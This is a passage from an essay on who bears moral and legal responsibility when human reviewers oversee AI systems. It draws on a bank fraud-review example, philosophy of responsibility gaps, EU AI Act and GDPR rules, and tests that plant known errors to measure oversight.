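The second premise may be false if the reviewer had control earlier, because her responsibility may trace back to that time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls such responsibility derivative.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not steer during the seizure, but when he decided to drive he knew he might have one, so he may still be responsible.

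A person who knowingly accepts an impossible job can be in a similar position. Suppose the bank hires a head of compliance for $400,000 a year to certify that human review catches the model's mistakes. She knows that 96 seconds is too short for that review and has other job offers, but she signs anyway. If the bank then freezes innocent customers' accounts, having had no time to look at them is a weak excuse, because she could have refused to sign.

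The argument is much weaker against a junior reviewer who learns about the quota in her second week and needs the wages. She knew less when she took the job and had fewer alternatives once she understood it. Refusing might also have achieved little, because the bank could have hired someone else. This does not fully excuse her, since the next person could say the same, but it makes her contribution to the harm smaller.

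Even when tracing works, the blame should fit the earlier decision it leads to. The reviewer might be to blame for taking the job or for staying silent about the quota, but not for each mistaken freeze as if she'd had time to investigate it. If she tells her manager in writing that she can properly check only 48 accounts a day, and he keeps the quota at 300, the blame is mainly his under the tracing argument.

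Someone who lacks the time to do a job may still be able to avoid claiming to have done it. If Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening patients' files, as former employees said, the average of 1.2 seconds per claim does not excuse them, because they knew they hadn't judged the claims.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses tracing to argue that someone can still be responsible when people lose control of an AI system. It compares the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon to an officer who arms a child soldier. Both know that something terrible may happen and that they won't be able to stop it.

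That seems right about commanders. But *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also names the occupant of a self-driving car as an obvious person to hold responsible, because he knows that such cars sometimes hit people and chooses to use one anyway. A taxi passenger knows the same about taxis, yet we don't usually blame her when the driver hits a cyclist. Knowing about a risk and benefiting from it are not enough to make someone responsible. It also matters whether the person could reasonably have been expected to avoid or reduce the risk, and doing so is much easier for a commander choosing a weapon than for an employee using a system her bank chose.

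### Owing an explanation

Someone who doesn't deserve blame may still owe an explanation. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him.

Kiener argues that a person who causes a harm must answer for it if she had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong. Drivers must guard against collisions, so the lorry driver owes the parents an answer. His answer may simply be that he did his best and could not stop in time, but he may also need to acknowledge his part or apologise.

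This differs from *strict liability*, a legal rule under which a person may have to pay or face punishment for an act regardless of fault, even if she took proper care. The lorry driver, by contrast, can avoid blame by showing that he was careful, but he still has to answer the parents' questions.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* distinguishes two ways people can answer for their conduct without accepting blame. They can offer a justification, which means showing that the conduct was not wrong, or an excuse, which means admitting that something went wrong but explaining why it would be unfair to blame them. The reviewer can offer an excuse by telling the customer that she approved the freeze, that her screen showed two transfers, and that she had a minute and a half to decide.

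That answer would be easy for her to give and might help the customer find out who caused the mistake. But the bank may forbid it, perhaps because it reveals the quota. She would then take the blame without being allowed to give the explanation that might clear her.

Unlike Kiener, the philosopher David Shoemaker thinks the lorry driver has nothing to answer for, because the accident does not reflect his judgement and gives him no reason to drive differently. Kiener presents his view as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. One could also say that the driver owes the parents information and sympathy as a matter of ordinary decency, not responsibility. The two sides would probably ask the driver to do much the same thing.

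Compensation is also a separate matter. The customer owes a fee for the bounced rent payment whether or not anyone was careless. It seems fair for the bank, rather than the reviewer, to pay it, because the bank froze the account to protect itself and can spread such costs across all its customers.

### The responsibility gap

If neither the reviewer nor anyone else could have prevented a harm, blaming anyone for it may be unfair. Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would make such cases common. With an ordinary machine, he explained, the operating manual describes what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

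A learning machine doesn't fit this division because it keeps changing while people use it. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from traffic and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. The system learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. The manufacturer could not have predicted this mistake, and the operator didn't choose it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a widening gap in responsibility.

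Matthias's argument relies heavily on nobody being able to predict the particular mistake. But a lift manufacturer can predict that its system will sometimes make people wait too long, and it could limit every wait to five minutes. Matthias rightly replies that statistics about a machine's errors do not guarantee that it won't make one, but a careless driver is to blame even if he could not have predicted which pedestrian he would hit. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers.

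Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly take the blame | Nobody could have predicted or prevented the freeze |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their actions to the people affected | The reviewer cannot tell the customer why the model flagged him |
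| Public accountability | An official who can explain a public decision | A benefits office relies on a contractor that won't disclose how its system works |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to do it | The manager treats the threshold as a purely technical setting |

These gaps need different remedies. A better explanation on the reviewer's screen might help her answer the customer, but it would not make the manager care about wrongful freezes.

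Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that responsibility gaps can arise without machine learning. Large organisations produced such gaps long before AI, because each member contributes only a little to an outcome. Horizon did not use machine learning, but for years sub-postmasters could not get the Post Office to explain the shortfalls Horizon showed in their accounts.

Some critics deny that AI creates a special gap in responsibility, a position taken in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Other critics accept that sometimes nobody is to blame, but see nothing new in this. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault. Society accepts this if the builders took every reasonable precaution, and Simpson and Müller think it could accept failures of AI systems on similar terms.

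Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they object that Simpson and Müller assume an answer to the hardest question, which is what precautions would be reasonable for an AI system. If several companies and users shape the system's behaviour, it may be unclear who should have taken which precaution.

A case can also look like a responsibility gap when several people are at fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 and killed nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another person had not checked them, and the ship had design flaws. It was hard to work out how much responsibility each person bore, but people were still responsible.

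The Tempe crash is more like the ferry case than Matthias's lift. The operator looked away, and Uber had removed the second employee, disabled Volvo's emergency braking and rarely checked on its operators. None of this depended on a machine learning something no one could have foreseen.

Kiener argues that AI usually produces too many responsible people rather than too few, since engineers, testers, regulators and users may all have had a duty to guard against the same harm. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* adds that one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. If an AI agent forwards a confidential manuscript, its user and its developer may each have to answer for it in full, even if the other has already done so. This works better for explanations than for damages, because damages have to be divided.

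A true responsibility gap might not always matter. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a programmer can stop a system from repeating a mistake without anyone being punished, and that people can honour a victim in other ways, such as with a funeral. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents some of these gaps as an advantage of autonomous machines. But a technical fix requires someone who wants to pay for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can always escape blame will have less reason to prevent harm, and that victims will be less likely to get compensation.

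### Pressure to blame the nearest person

A responsibility gap can make unfair blame more likely. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the philosopher John Danaher, who suggested in 2016 that people who find no proper target for their anger about a harm may look for a scapegoat. This is plausible, but a philosophical argument can't establish how often it happens.

The bank reviewer is easy to blame. The fraud model cannot feel anything, so punishing it would achieve nothing, and the bank has already told everyone that she was there to prevent mistakes.

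An organisation that fears a responsibility gap has a reason to create a job for someone who approves every decision, because there is then always somebody to hold responsible. Matthias considered this solution for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, with an expert checking each diagnosis and taking responsibility for it. He rejected the idea because the machine was meant for places that had no expert.

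He did not discuss what now seems the more common case, where an organisation has an expert but gives her too little time. Her presence does not close the gap. If nobody could have caught the mistake, her signature doesn't make it fair to blame her. If the manager could have prevented it, he was responsible all along and there was no gap, though her signature makes his responsibility harder to see.

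### Liability without fault

The law often holds people and companies accountable for harm they could not have prevented. A construction company that blasts rock may have to pay for a neighbour's cracked wall, even if it took every precaution. This can be fair because the company chose a dangerous activity and profits from it. It can also insure itself or do less blasting, whereas the neighbour has no control over the blasting. Having to pay does not imply that the company did anything wrong. This kind of accountability, called strict liability, is harder to defend in criminal law, because a conviction usually implies wrongdoing.

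*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. This is often fair even if the employer did nothing wrong at the time, since it hires and trains its staff, sets their quotas and keeps the profits. But it usually applies only if the employee did something wrong. A customer who sues the bank on this basis therefore has to argue that the reviewer was careless. Even if the bank pays all the damages, the judgment might still name her. If the customer instead sued the bank for its own carelessness in setting the quota, he would not need to argue that she was careless.

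Military commanders can also be held responsible for crimes they did not commit or order. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who had committed atrocities in the Philippines. His lawyers argued that American attacks had cut his communications. When the US Supreme Court let the sentence stand in 1946, Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that the United States was condemning Yamashita for losing control that its own forces had done their best to destroy.

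Modern rules of command responsibility depend more clearly on control. To convict a military commander on this basis under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court must find that he had effective control over the forces, that he knew or should have known in the circumstances about their crimes, and that he failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within his power. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba of crimes that his troops had committed in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate troops in another country.

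To be held responsible, a commander must therefore have power over his soldiers, but he doesn't have to control every shot they fire. Command responsibility thus fits the manager who sets the bank's quota better than the reviewer who works under it.

### Stretching managers

There is also a business argument for holding managers accountable for more than they control. In *Designing High-Performance Jobs* (2005), Robert Simons, a professor at Harvard Business School, compares the resources a manager commands with the results she has to deliver. If she is accountable for more than she controls, she cannot reach her targets just by giving orders. She has to persuade other departments and find new ways of working, which can encourage innovation. Simons calls this mismatch the *entrepreneurial gap*.

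Suppose a product manager is accountable for customer satisfaction but does not run the delivery department. She might find that most complaints are about late parcels and persuade the delivery manager to change his schedule. If the company had judged her only on the product, she might never have asked him to. Chester Barnard's salesman, who cannot order customers to buy, is in a similar position.

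Simons recommends the gap only for some jobs. He thinks a manager's resources and the support she gets from colleagues should together match what the company demands of her. Without enough support, she can't reach her target.

Most of the conditions that make the gap useful for the product manager are missing for the bank reviewer. She can't negotiate with the fraud model, her colleagues have their own 300 accounts to review, and she has no spare time to invent anything. The product manager also answers for a broad result over months, so successes can make up for failures, while the reviewer answers for each freeze separately. Simons's argument relies largely on examples of companies and managers, so it is better evidence that stretching people can work than that it usually does.

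### Whether accountability reduces automation bias

If accountability made reviewers check more carefully, that would be a reason to impose it even on people with limited control. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flying task with an automated aid. They told some participants they would be accountable for a particular aspect of their performance.

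Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. What people are accountable for therefore matters, and a bank that judges its reviewers mainly by how many accounts they clear should not expect the same benefit.

In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, however, telling professional pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots were more likely to feel accountable.

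These experiments are more than 25 years old, and the aids in them were far simpler than current AI systems. The drone study by Faas and colleagues is newer but did not vary accountability. It does show that people who feel less responsible do not always make worse decisions. The participants who felt least responsible made the best decisions, after the AI system had removed every wrong option.

The flying task also gave participants a chance to do better, because they could check other instruments for the aid's mistakes and act on what they saw. Accountability can make people use such a chance, but it cannot give the bank reviewer access to the payment network's record.

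### Controllability and informativeness

The argument from control resembles an accounting rule for judging managers. Under the *controllability principle*, a company should evaluate managers only on results they can control or significantly influence. For example, a factory manager should answer for wasted material but not for a rise in the world price of steel.

The economist Bengt Holmström derived a different rule in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). He studied how an employer should set an employee's pay when it cannot see how hard she works. His *informativeness principle* is that her pay should depend on any measure that reveals something new about her effort, whether or not she controls that measure.

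Write a for her effort, x for the result and y for an additional measure. The additional measure is useless if the probability of seeing x and y together can be split as follows:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

Suppose the joint probability of the result, x, and a second measure, y, can be split into two factors, with the worker's effort appearing only in the factor that doesn't contain y. Then y adds no information about how hard she worked once the employer knows the result. If the probability cannot be split in this way, y is worth using, at least if the employer can observe it for free.

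The two principles differ on whether the reviewer's evaluation should include her colleagues' results. She has no control over how many mistakes they miss, so a strict reading of the controllability principle would exclude those results. The other principle would include them because they are informative about her work. Suppose she missed nine mistakes yesterday. If colleagues with similar queues also missed about nine, the model probably performed worse than usual, and the comparison protects her from blame. If they missed two, she may have been careless.

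The principles can also conflict in the other direction. The reviewer has full control over how long each file stays open on her screen, but if reviewers can leave a file open while they do something else, that time may be nearly worthless as a measure of effort.

Informativeness also explains what is wrong with punishing her for a single mistake. Suppose half of the bank's reviewers are careful and half are careless. With 96 seconds and a false record, careful reviewers miss the mistake 90 percent of the time and careless ones 95 percent. A miss then raises the chance that a reviewer is careless from 50 percent to only 51 percent. With ten minutes and a correct record, careful reviewers might miss it 10 percent of the time and careless ones 70 percent. A miss would then raise that chance to about 88 percent.

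But Holmström's principle is about incentives, not blame. In his model, the employer designs the pay so that working hard is the employee's best choice, so it expects her to work hard. It still pays her less after a bad result, because otherwise she would have no reason to make the effort. That may be acceptable for a bonus she agreed to in advance, especially if her basic pay makes up for the risk, but it would be unfair to tell her she lost the bonus because she was lazy.

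### Where a penalty reduces harm

Penalties may still be worthwhile when nobody deserves blame, if they make people more careful. Whether they do depends on who can prevent the mistakes and how much money or effort that takes.

Suppose nine wrong recommendations a day get past the reviewer when she works normally, and each costs a customer $100. If she works an hour of unpaid overtime, which is worth $40 to her, she catches one more. The bank, as the deployer, could correct the duplicated transfers and show reviewers the payment network's record. This would cost it $150 a day and prevent six of the mistakes. Each side does whatever is cheaper for it:

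| Who pays | Penalty per mistake | Response | Mistakes left | Penalties per day | Harm to customers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | None | 9 | $0 | $900 |
| Reviewer | $30 | None | 9 | $270 | $900 |
| Reviewer | $50 | Works overtime | 8 | $400 | $800 |
| Reviewer | $100 | Works overtime | 8 | $800 | $800 |
| Bank | $30 | Fixes the system | 3 | $90 | $300 |

A $30 penalty on the reviewer prevents nothing, because overtime would cost her $40 and save her only $30. She pays the $270 instead. If the money goes to the customers, she is in effect their insurer. If the bank keeps it, she is poorer and the customers are no better off.

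A penalty of $50 per mistake does some good, because the reviewer spends $40 worth of her time to prevent $100 of harm. But she also pays $400 a day for eight mistakes she can't prevent, and doubling the penalty only doubles what she pays. A $30 penalty achieved nothing when the reviewer had to pay it, but it is enough to make the bank fix the system when the bank pays instead, because the repair costs $150 and saves the bank $180 in penalties.

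Penalising the reviewer can even discourage the bank from fixing its faulty system. If the bank keeps her $50 penalties, it collects $400 a day while the system stays faulty. Fixing it would leave at most three mistakes a day and cut that income to at most $150.

Getting her to catch one of the three remaining mistakes might still be worthwhile, if the repair hasn't already prevented the one she would have found. The bank could pay her for the overtime without penalizing her. A penalty could also lead her to protect herself in ways that don't help customers. If the bank punishes only wrongful freezes, she can release every doubtful account, which lets more fraudsters through.

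A penalty on the person who signs can work well when checking would catch the errors. Suppose a lawyer's draft brief contains nine invented citations, and she could find all nine by spending an hour looking up the brief's citations. A sanction large enough to make that hour worthwhile would lead her to remove them all.

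## Giving the accountable person real authority

Penalties on the reviewer helped little in that example because she could catch only one more mistake, even with an hour of overtime. The bank could instead keep her accountable and change her job so that she can catch most of the mistakes. She would need enough time, evidence that does not come from the fraud model, and the power to act on what she finds.

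### Fewer cases and safe pauses

At ten minutes per account, 300 accounts take 50 hours, so the bank would need seven reviewers instead of one to carry out the review it already claims to do. If this is too expensive, the bank could raise the score at which accounts join the queue and accept that it will miss more fraud. It could also let the model decide cases where a mistake does little harm, and record them as automatic decisions. The reviewer's name would then appear only on the 48 accounts she has time to check.

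If the bank limits each reviewer's caseload, some cases will have to wait when volume rises, so the bank has to decide what happens to an account in the meantime. If the account stays frozen, an honest customer's rent payment bounces before anyone reviews his case. If it stays open, a thief may empty it. The bank could instead hold only the suspicious $2,000 transfer and let other payments through. A mistake would then delay only one payment, so the reviewer could spend an hour on the case.

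This works because most payments can wait an hour. A car that stops in fast traffic may cause a crash, and a plane in the air can't stop at all. In such cases people have to use their authority before the system starts, by deciding what it may do.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes a way to give the accountable person authority over AI agents. In its main example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour. If she approves each action, she saves no time. If she only reviews overall patterns later, the agent may already have sent confidential results to a journalist. So she sets rules in advance. For example, the agent may schedule meetings and draft routine replies, but must ask her before it sends anything about unpublished work. Afterwards, she reads the logs and improves the rules.

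This gives her authority when she has time to think. But she may write a bad rule, the agent may misapply or break a good one, and she may overlook the problem in the logs. The proposal is a philosophical argument, so it does not show how often such rules would prevent harm.

### Evidence the reviewer can use

Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for noticing that an AI system has gone wrong: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. For the duplicated transfer, a link to the payment network's record would meet the first condition. She could still miss the record if the link were behind four menus, or see one transfer there without realising that the model had counted two.

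The bank could help with all three by telling reviewers when the model tends to fail. If it knows that its software sometimes records a transfer twice, it can mark every pair of transfers that have the same amount and time, and show the network's record beside them. Reviewers could then spend their extra minutes on those accounts. The marks would help only with faults the bank already knew about.

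Like the bankers Lee and colleagues interviewed, reviewers need reasons they can pass on to customers. The reviewer could tell the customer that the bank had recorded two transfers of $2,000 within a minute, and invite him to send a receipt if he had made only one.

The customer knows how many transfers he made, so if he hears the actual reason, he can correct a mistake that neither the model nor the reviewer could see. The German loan consultants who invented reasons lost this check on their system. A bank can't always be so open, however, because a real thief would learn which pattern to avoid, and laws against money laundering may forbid the bank to warn a suspect. In those cases, someone else with access to the records should examine the customer's complaint.

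### An override that works

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish between an overseer's capability to intervene and the feasibility of doing so. Capability includes authority, but also skill, an understanding of the situation, coordination with others and willingness to act. Feasibility depends on things like effort, cost and how often the person has to intervene. A release button gives the reviewer authority, but she may be unwilling to use it if overrides reduce her bonus, and a three-minute form for each release makes frequent overrides infeasible.

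Besides making a release as easy as a freeze, the bank could let it take effect at once. It could also judge reviewers by how many of their overrides turn out to be right. Suppose the model makes 30 mistakes in a day. One reviewer reverses 30 recommendations and is right about 27 of them, while another reverses three and is right about all three. The first corrects nine times as many mistakes and introduces three new ones, but a bank that rewards low override rates would prefer the second.

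A reviewer also needs protection from reprisal. The bank should not punish her for an override that was reasonable given what she knew, even if the customer turns out to be a thief. But it must be able to discipline a reviewer who releases every account to finish early.

An override helps only one customer, but a fault in the bank's records may affect hundreds. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate *real-time* oversight of single outputs from *systemic* oversight, in which people look for patterns and redesign or retrain the system. They add a *compliance* layer for enforcing laws and contracts. People in one layer can alert those in another. If the reviewer finds four duplicated transfers in a morning, she needs a way to reach someone who can repair the software.

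The bank could also give her the right to suspend all freezes based on a pair of identical transfers while she waits, for an hour or until a manager takes over. It would hesitate to let a junior employee stop the entire fraud model, because that would leave customers unprotected.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers a good deal of this. It applies to *high-risk* AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public services. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to:

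- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

Article 26(2) adds a duty for deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The two articles depend on each other because the developer can supply a release button, but the deployer decides whether the reviewer loses her bonus for using it.

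Neither article sets a minimum time per case or forbids reprisals. A deployer that gives its reviewers 96 seconds per case has arguably failed to give them the necessary support, and one that punishes overrides has arguably not given them authority. But the articles are worded generally, so a regulator or court would have to interpret them that way.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

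Even then, both articles probably wouldn't apply to the bank's fraud model, because the Act's list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. A tool that decides loan applications, like the one at the German bank, is much more likely to be covered.

Developers can also claim an exception for a listed system that they judge to pose no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that people may still rely too heavily on such a system, and that no authority checks the developer's judgement before launch. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so most credit scoring should remain high-risk.

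### Awareness of automation bias

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias named in the AI Act, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier rule in EU law that names one. The Act's wording is weak, requiring only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the bias. But Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so Laux and Ruschemeier argue that developers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely. In their view, a developer who thought a paragraph in the manual was enough would be misreading the Act.

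Awareness is a doubtful remedy for automation bias because the causes include tiredness, workload, training, task complexity and screen design. The bank reviewer would still have only 96 seconds per account, even with a good understanding of the bias. The developer controls the screen and the manual, while the deployer controls most of the other factors. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only among the developer's duties.

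Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty to guard against automation bias as far as they control its causes. If the competence and support required by Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act are meant to make oversight effective, they should include some protection against this bias, which the Act explicitly names. This reading seems sensible, but Laux and Ruschemeier present it only as plausible, and no court can apply the duties until they take effect.

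A developer could also overdo its warnings. If it urges reviewers to doubt every recommendation, they may release accounts that thieves have taken over. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the harm from such mistakes would fall on the deployer and the people affected, so the developer might prefer too many warnings to too few.

It would be hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular mistake. A reviewer who approved one wrong freeze may have trusted the model too much, or she may have been working from a false record. Laux and Ruschemeier think that showing a bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and that courts would have to rely on experts. The experts could look at what the overseers knew about the bias and at the time stamps on their decisions. Time stamps would help most in extreme cases, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim.

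### Reviewers under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made solely by machines, already applies and could cover the bank's freezes. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities explained that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. By this standard, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 by employing someone who is only allowed to click "approve".

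In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it even harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR through nominal review. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores help lenders decide whom to refuse. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on an automated result, even when the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. A deployer could therefore meet its duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

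On this reading, giving the reviewer authority would not be enough if she deferred to the model in nearly every case, as research on automation bias would predict. But a low override rate alone would not prove to a regulator that she had deferred.

The ruling also affects the bank's plan to check 48 accounts properly and let the model decide the other 252. Recording those 252 as automatic is more honest, but the bank's lawyers may object that Article 22 restricts automated decisions. If the current 96-second review would not count as human involvement either, keeping the reviewer's name on all 300 accounts gives the bank little legal protection.

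### Protection for people who override

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive contains the clearest protection from reprisal. It covers companies that organise work through apps, such as Uber and Deliveroo. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that the directive bans firing by algorithm and makes platforms explain how automated systems monitor and evaluate workers. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, workers can also have a person review significant decisions and contest decisions about their working conditions.

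Article 10 of the directive protects the platform's own staff who oversee these systems. They must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform must employ enough people for effective oversight, and it may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing this job.

Suppose a delivery company's software recommends suspending a courier because five customers reported missing meals. An employee calls the restaurant and learns that it packed the wrong bags. She can keep the courier on, and her employer is not allowed to penalize her for overriding the software. The bank reviewer doesn't have this protection because she doesn't work for a platform.

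| Rule | Time | Information | Power | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | "Necessary support", without a definition | The system's abilities and limits, and how to interpret its output | Override and safe stop, for people with the necessary authority | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | No specific rule | All the relevant data | Authority to change the decision | Now |
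| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Enough staff for effective oversight | Necessary training | Override, with protection from reprisal | Through national laws, due by 2 December 2026 |

All but four of the EU's 27 member states missed the directive's deadline, according to Stawiska's EUobserver article *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which draws on EUobserver's reporting, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had implemented parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

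In late November Human Rights Watch counted eight governments, including Germany's, that had not published a draft law to carry out the Platform Work Directive. On 25 September Germany's upper house had asked the government for a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The European Commission can take late countries to court, and in 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in carrying out a directive on whistleblowers.

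A fine does not help an employee in Germany who has lost her job for overriding an algorithm. People generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private employer, so until Germany passes a law implementing the directive, she would have to rely on whatever protection existing German employment law gives her.

### When authority does not help

None of these rules helps a person who cannot tell that the system is wrong. In the heart-sound study, a stop button would have helped only the few physicians who realised the AI system had broken down. Similarly, the right to brake does not help a driver who first learns of the danger 0.2 seconds before impact.

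Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to use their authority. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI systems get less practice and feedback, which can erode the expertise they need to oversee them. The analyst who used to investigate the bank's accounts from scratch had learned what honest customers do with their money, but a reviewer who has only seen accounts with a recommendation attached may not have. The bank could let her investigate some accounts each week without the model, but that again takes time.

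Adding a second person may not solve this. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. Two independent checks should catch more mistakes than one, but each person may check less carefully because the other is there. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring example with two official overseers, they found a risk of diffuse responsibility and a need to define each person's role more clearly.

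Extra authority can make the accountable person's position worse. Suppose the bank adds a release button and a stop button but keeps the 96 seconds and the false record. The reviewer catches no more mistakes than before, so customers gain nothing. But she can no longer defend herself by saying that she could not release an account, and the bank can say that she had two ways to prevent the harm and used neither.

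A deployer's compliance records could strengthen that reply. To show it has met Article 26(2), a bank might keep certificates that each reviewer is trained, competent and authorised. After a wrongful freeze, the same certificates would make it look as if the reviewer had everything she needed. But under the car engineers' ordering, authority she cannot use gives the bank no reason to hold her responsible for more.

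### Planting known errors

A deployer can find out what its reviewers can do before blaming them for anything. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which an overseer's presence alone does not show. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing an oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", though they doubt that lawmakers would require such a costly test for every high-risk system. Green proposes that agencies prove their oversight works before launch, which would also require this kind of test.

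Airport security offers a precedent. Software adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, and the airport records whether screeners spot them.

The bank could do much the same. Suppose it has ten reviewers and adds three wrong recommendations a day to each one's queue for 20 working days, or 600 in all. The accounts involved are fictional, so a missed error harms nobody, but they must look real. Some contain known faults such as duplicated transfers, and in others the model gives a wrong recommendation with high confidence. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, each queue already contains about 15 mistakes a day, so three more will not make errors unusually common.

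Everything else has to stay as it is on a normal day, including the quota, the screen and the bonus rules. The planted accounts should replace ordinary ones so that the queue stays at 300. The bank can tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but not when.

The bank then counts how many errors reviewers correct and how many they notice. Its log shows only the corrections. To learn about the rest, it could let reviewers mark any recommendation they doubt, and have an outside researcher keep these marks from their managers. Suppose they notice 180 of the 600 errors and correct 60:

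| What happened to the planted errors | Number | What reviewers probably lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed them | 420 | Time, information or skill |
| A reviewer noticed but did not correct them | 120 | Power |
| A reviewer corrected them | 60 | Nothing |

If the bank removed every obstacle to overriding and changed nothing else, its reviewers would correct at most 180 errors, or 30 percent instead of 10. That would be worth doing, but they would still miss the other 70 percent. To catch more, the bank would have to give reviewers more time or better evidence. It could repeat the test after each change to see whether the improvement was worth the cost.

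A reviewer who reversed every recommendation would correct all the planted errors, so the bank also has to count how often reviewers reverse correct recommendations. It should also check when each correction takes effect, because a customer's rent payment can still bounce if a "released" account stays frozen for three days while another department processes the request.

The bank should decide what result would be good enough before it sees any, and use the results to judge the job, not the individual reviewers. If it cut the bonuses of reviewers who missed the most planted accounts, they would learn to recognise the fictional ones, and the test would become another way to blame them.

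This kind of test works only where people agree on what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose developer says no group's selection rate should fall below 80 percent of the highest group's. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women for interviews, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and anti-discrimination law has its own standards. A tester could not simply conclude that an overseer who let this result through had missed an error.

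Planted errors also test only for failures that someone anticipated, so a good score does not show that reviewers would catch a new kind of fault. But if the bank's reviewers still miss most of the planted errors even with ten minutes per account and the payment network's record, giving them more authority will not protect customers, and the bank should stop recording them as the people who made the decisions.

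## Moving accountability to those who hold control

If the bank stops recording its reviewers as the decision-makers, somebody else must be accountable when a customer's rent payment bounces. The obvious candidates are the people who can change the quota, correct the transfer records or replace the fraud model. Britain has passed a law that moves accountability this way for self-driving cars, although most of the law is not yet in force.

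### The user-in-charge

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person in the driving seat becomes a *user-in-charge* when an approved self-driving feature is on. She could take the controls, but while the car is driving itself, she commits no offence through the way it drives, even if it speeds, runs a red light or kills a cyclist.

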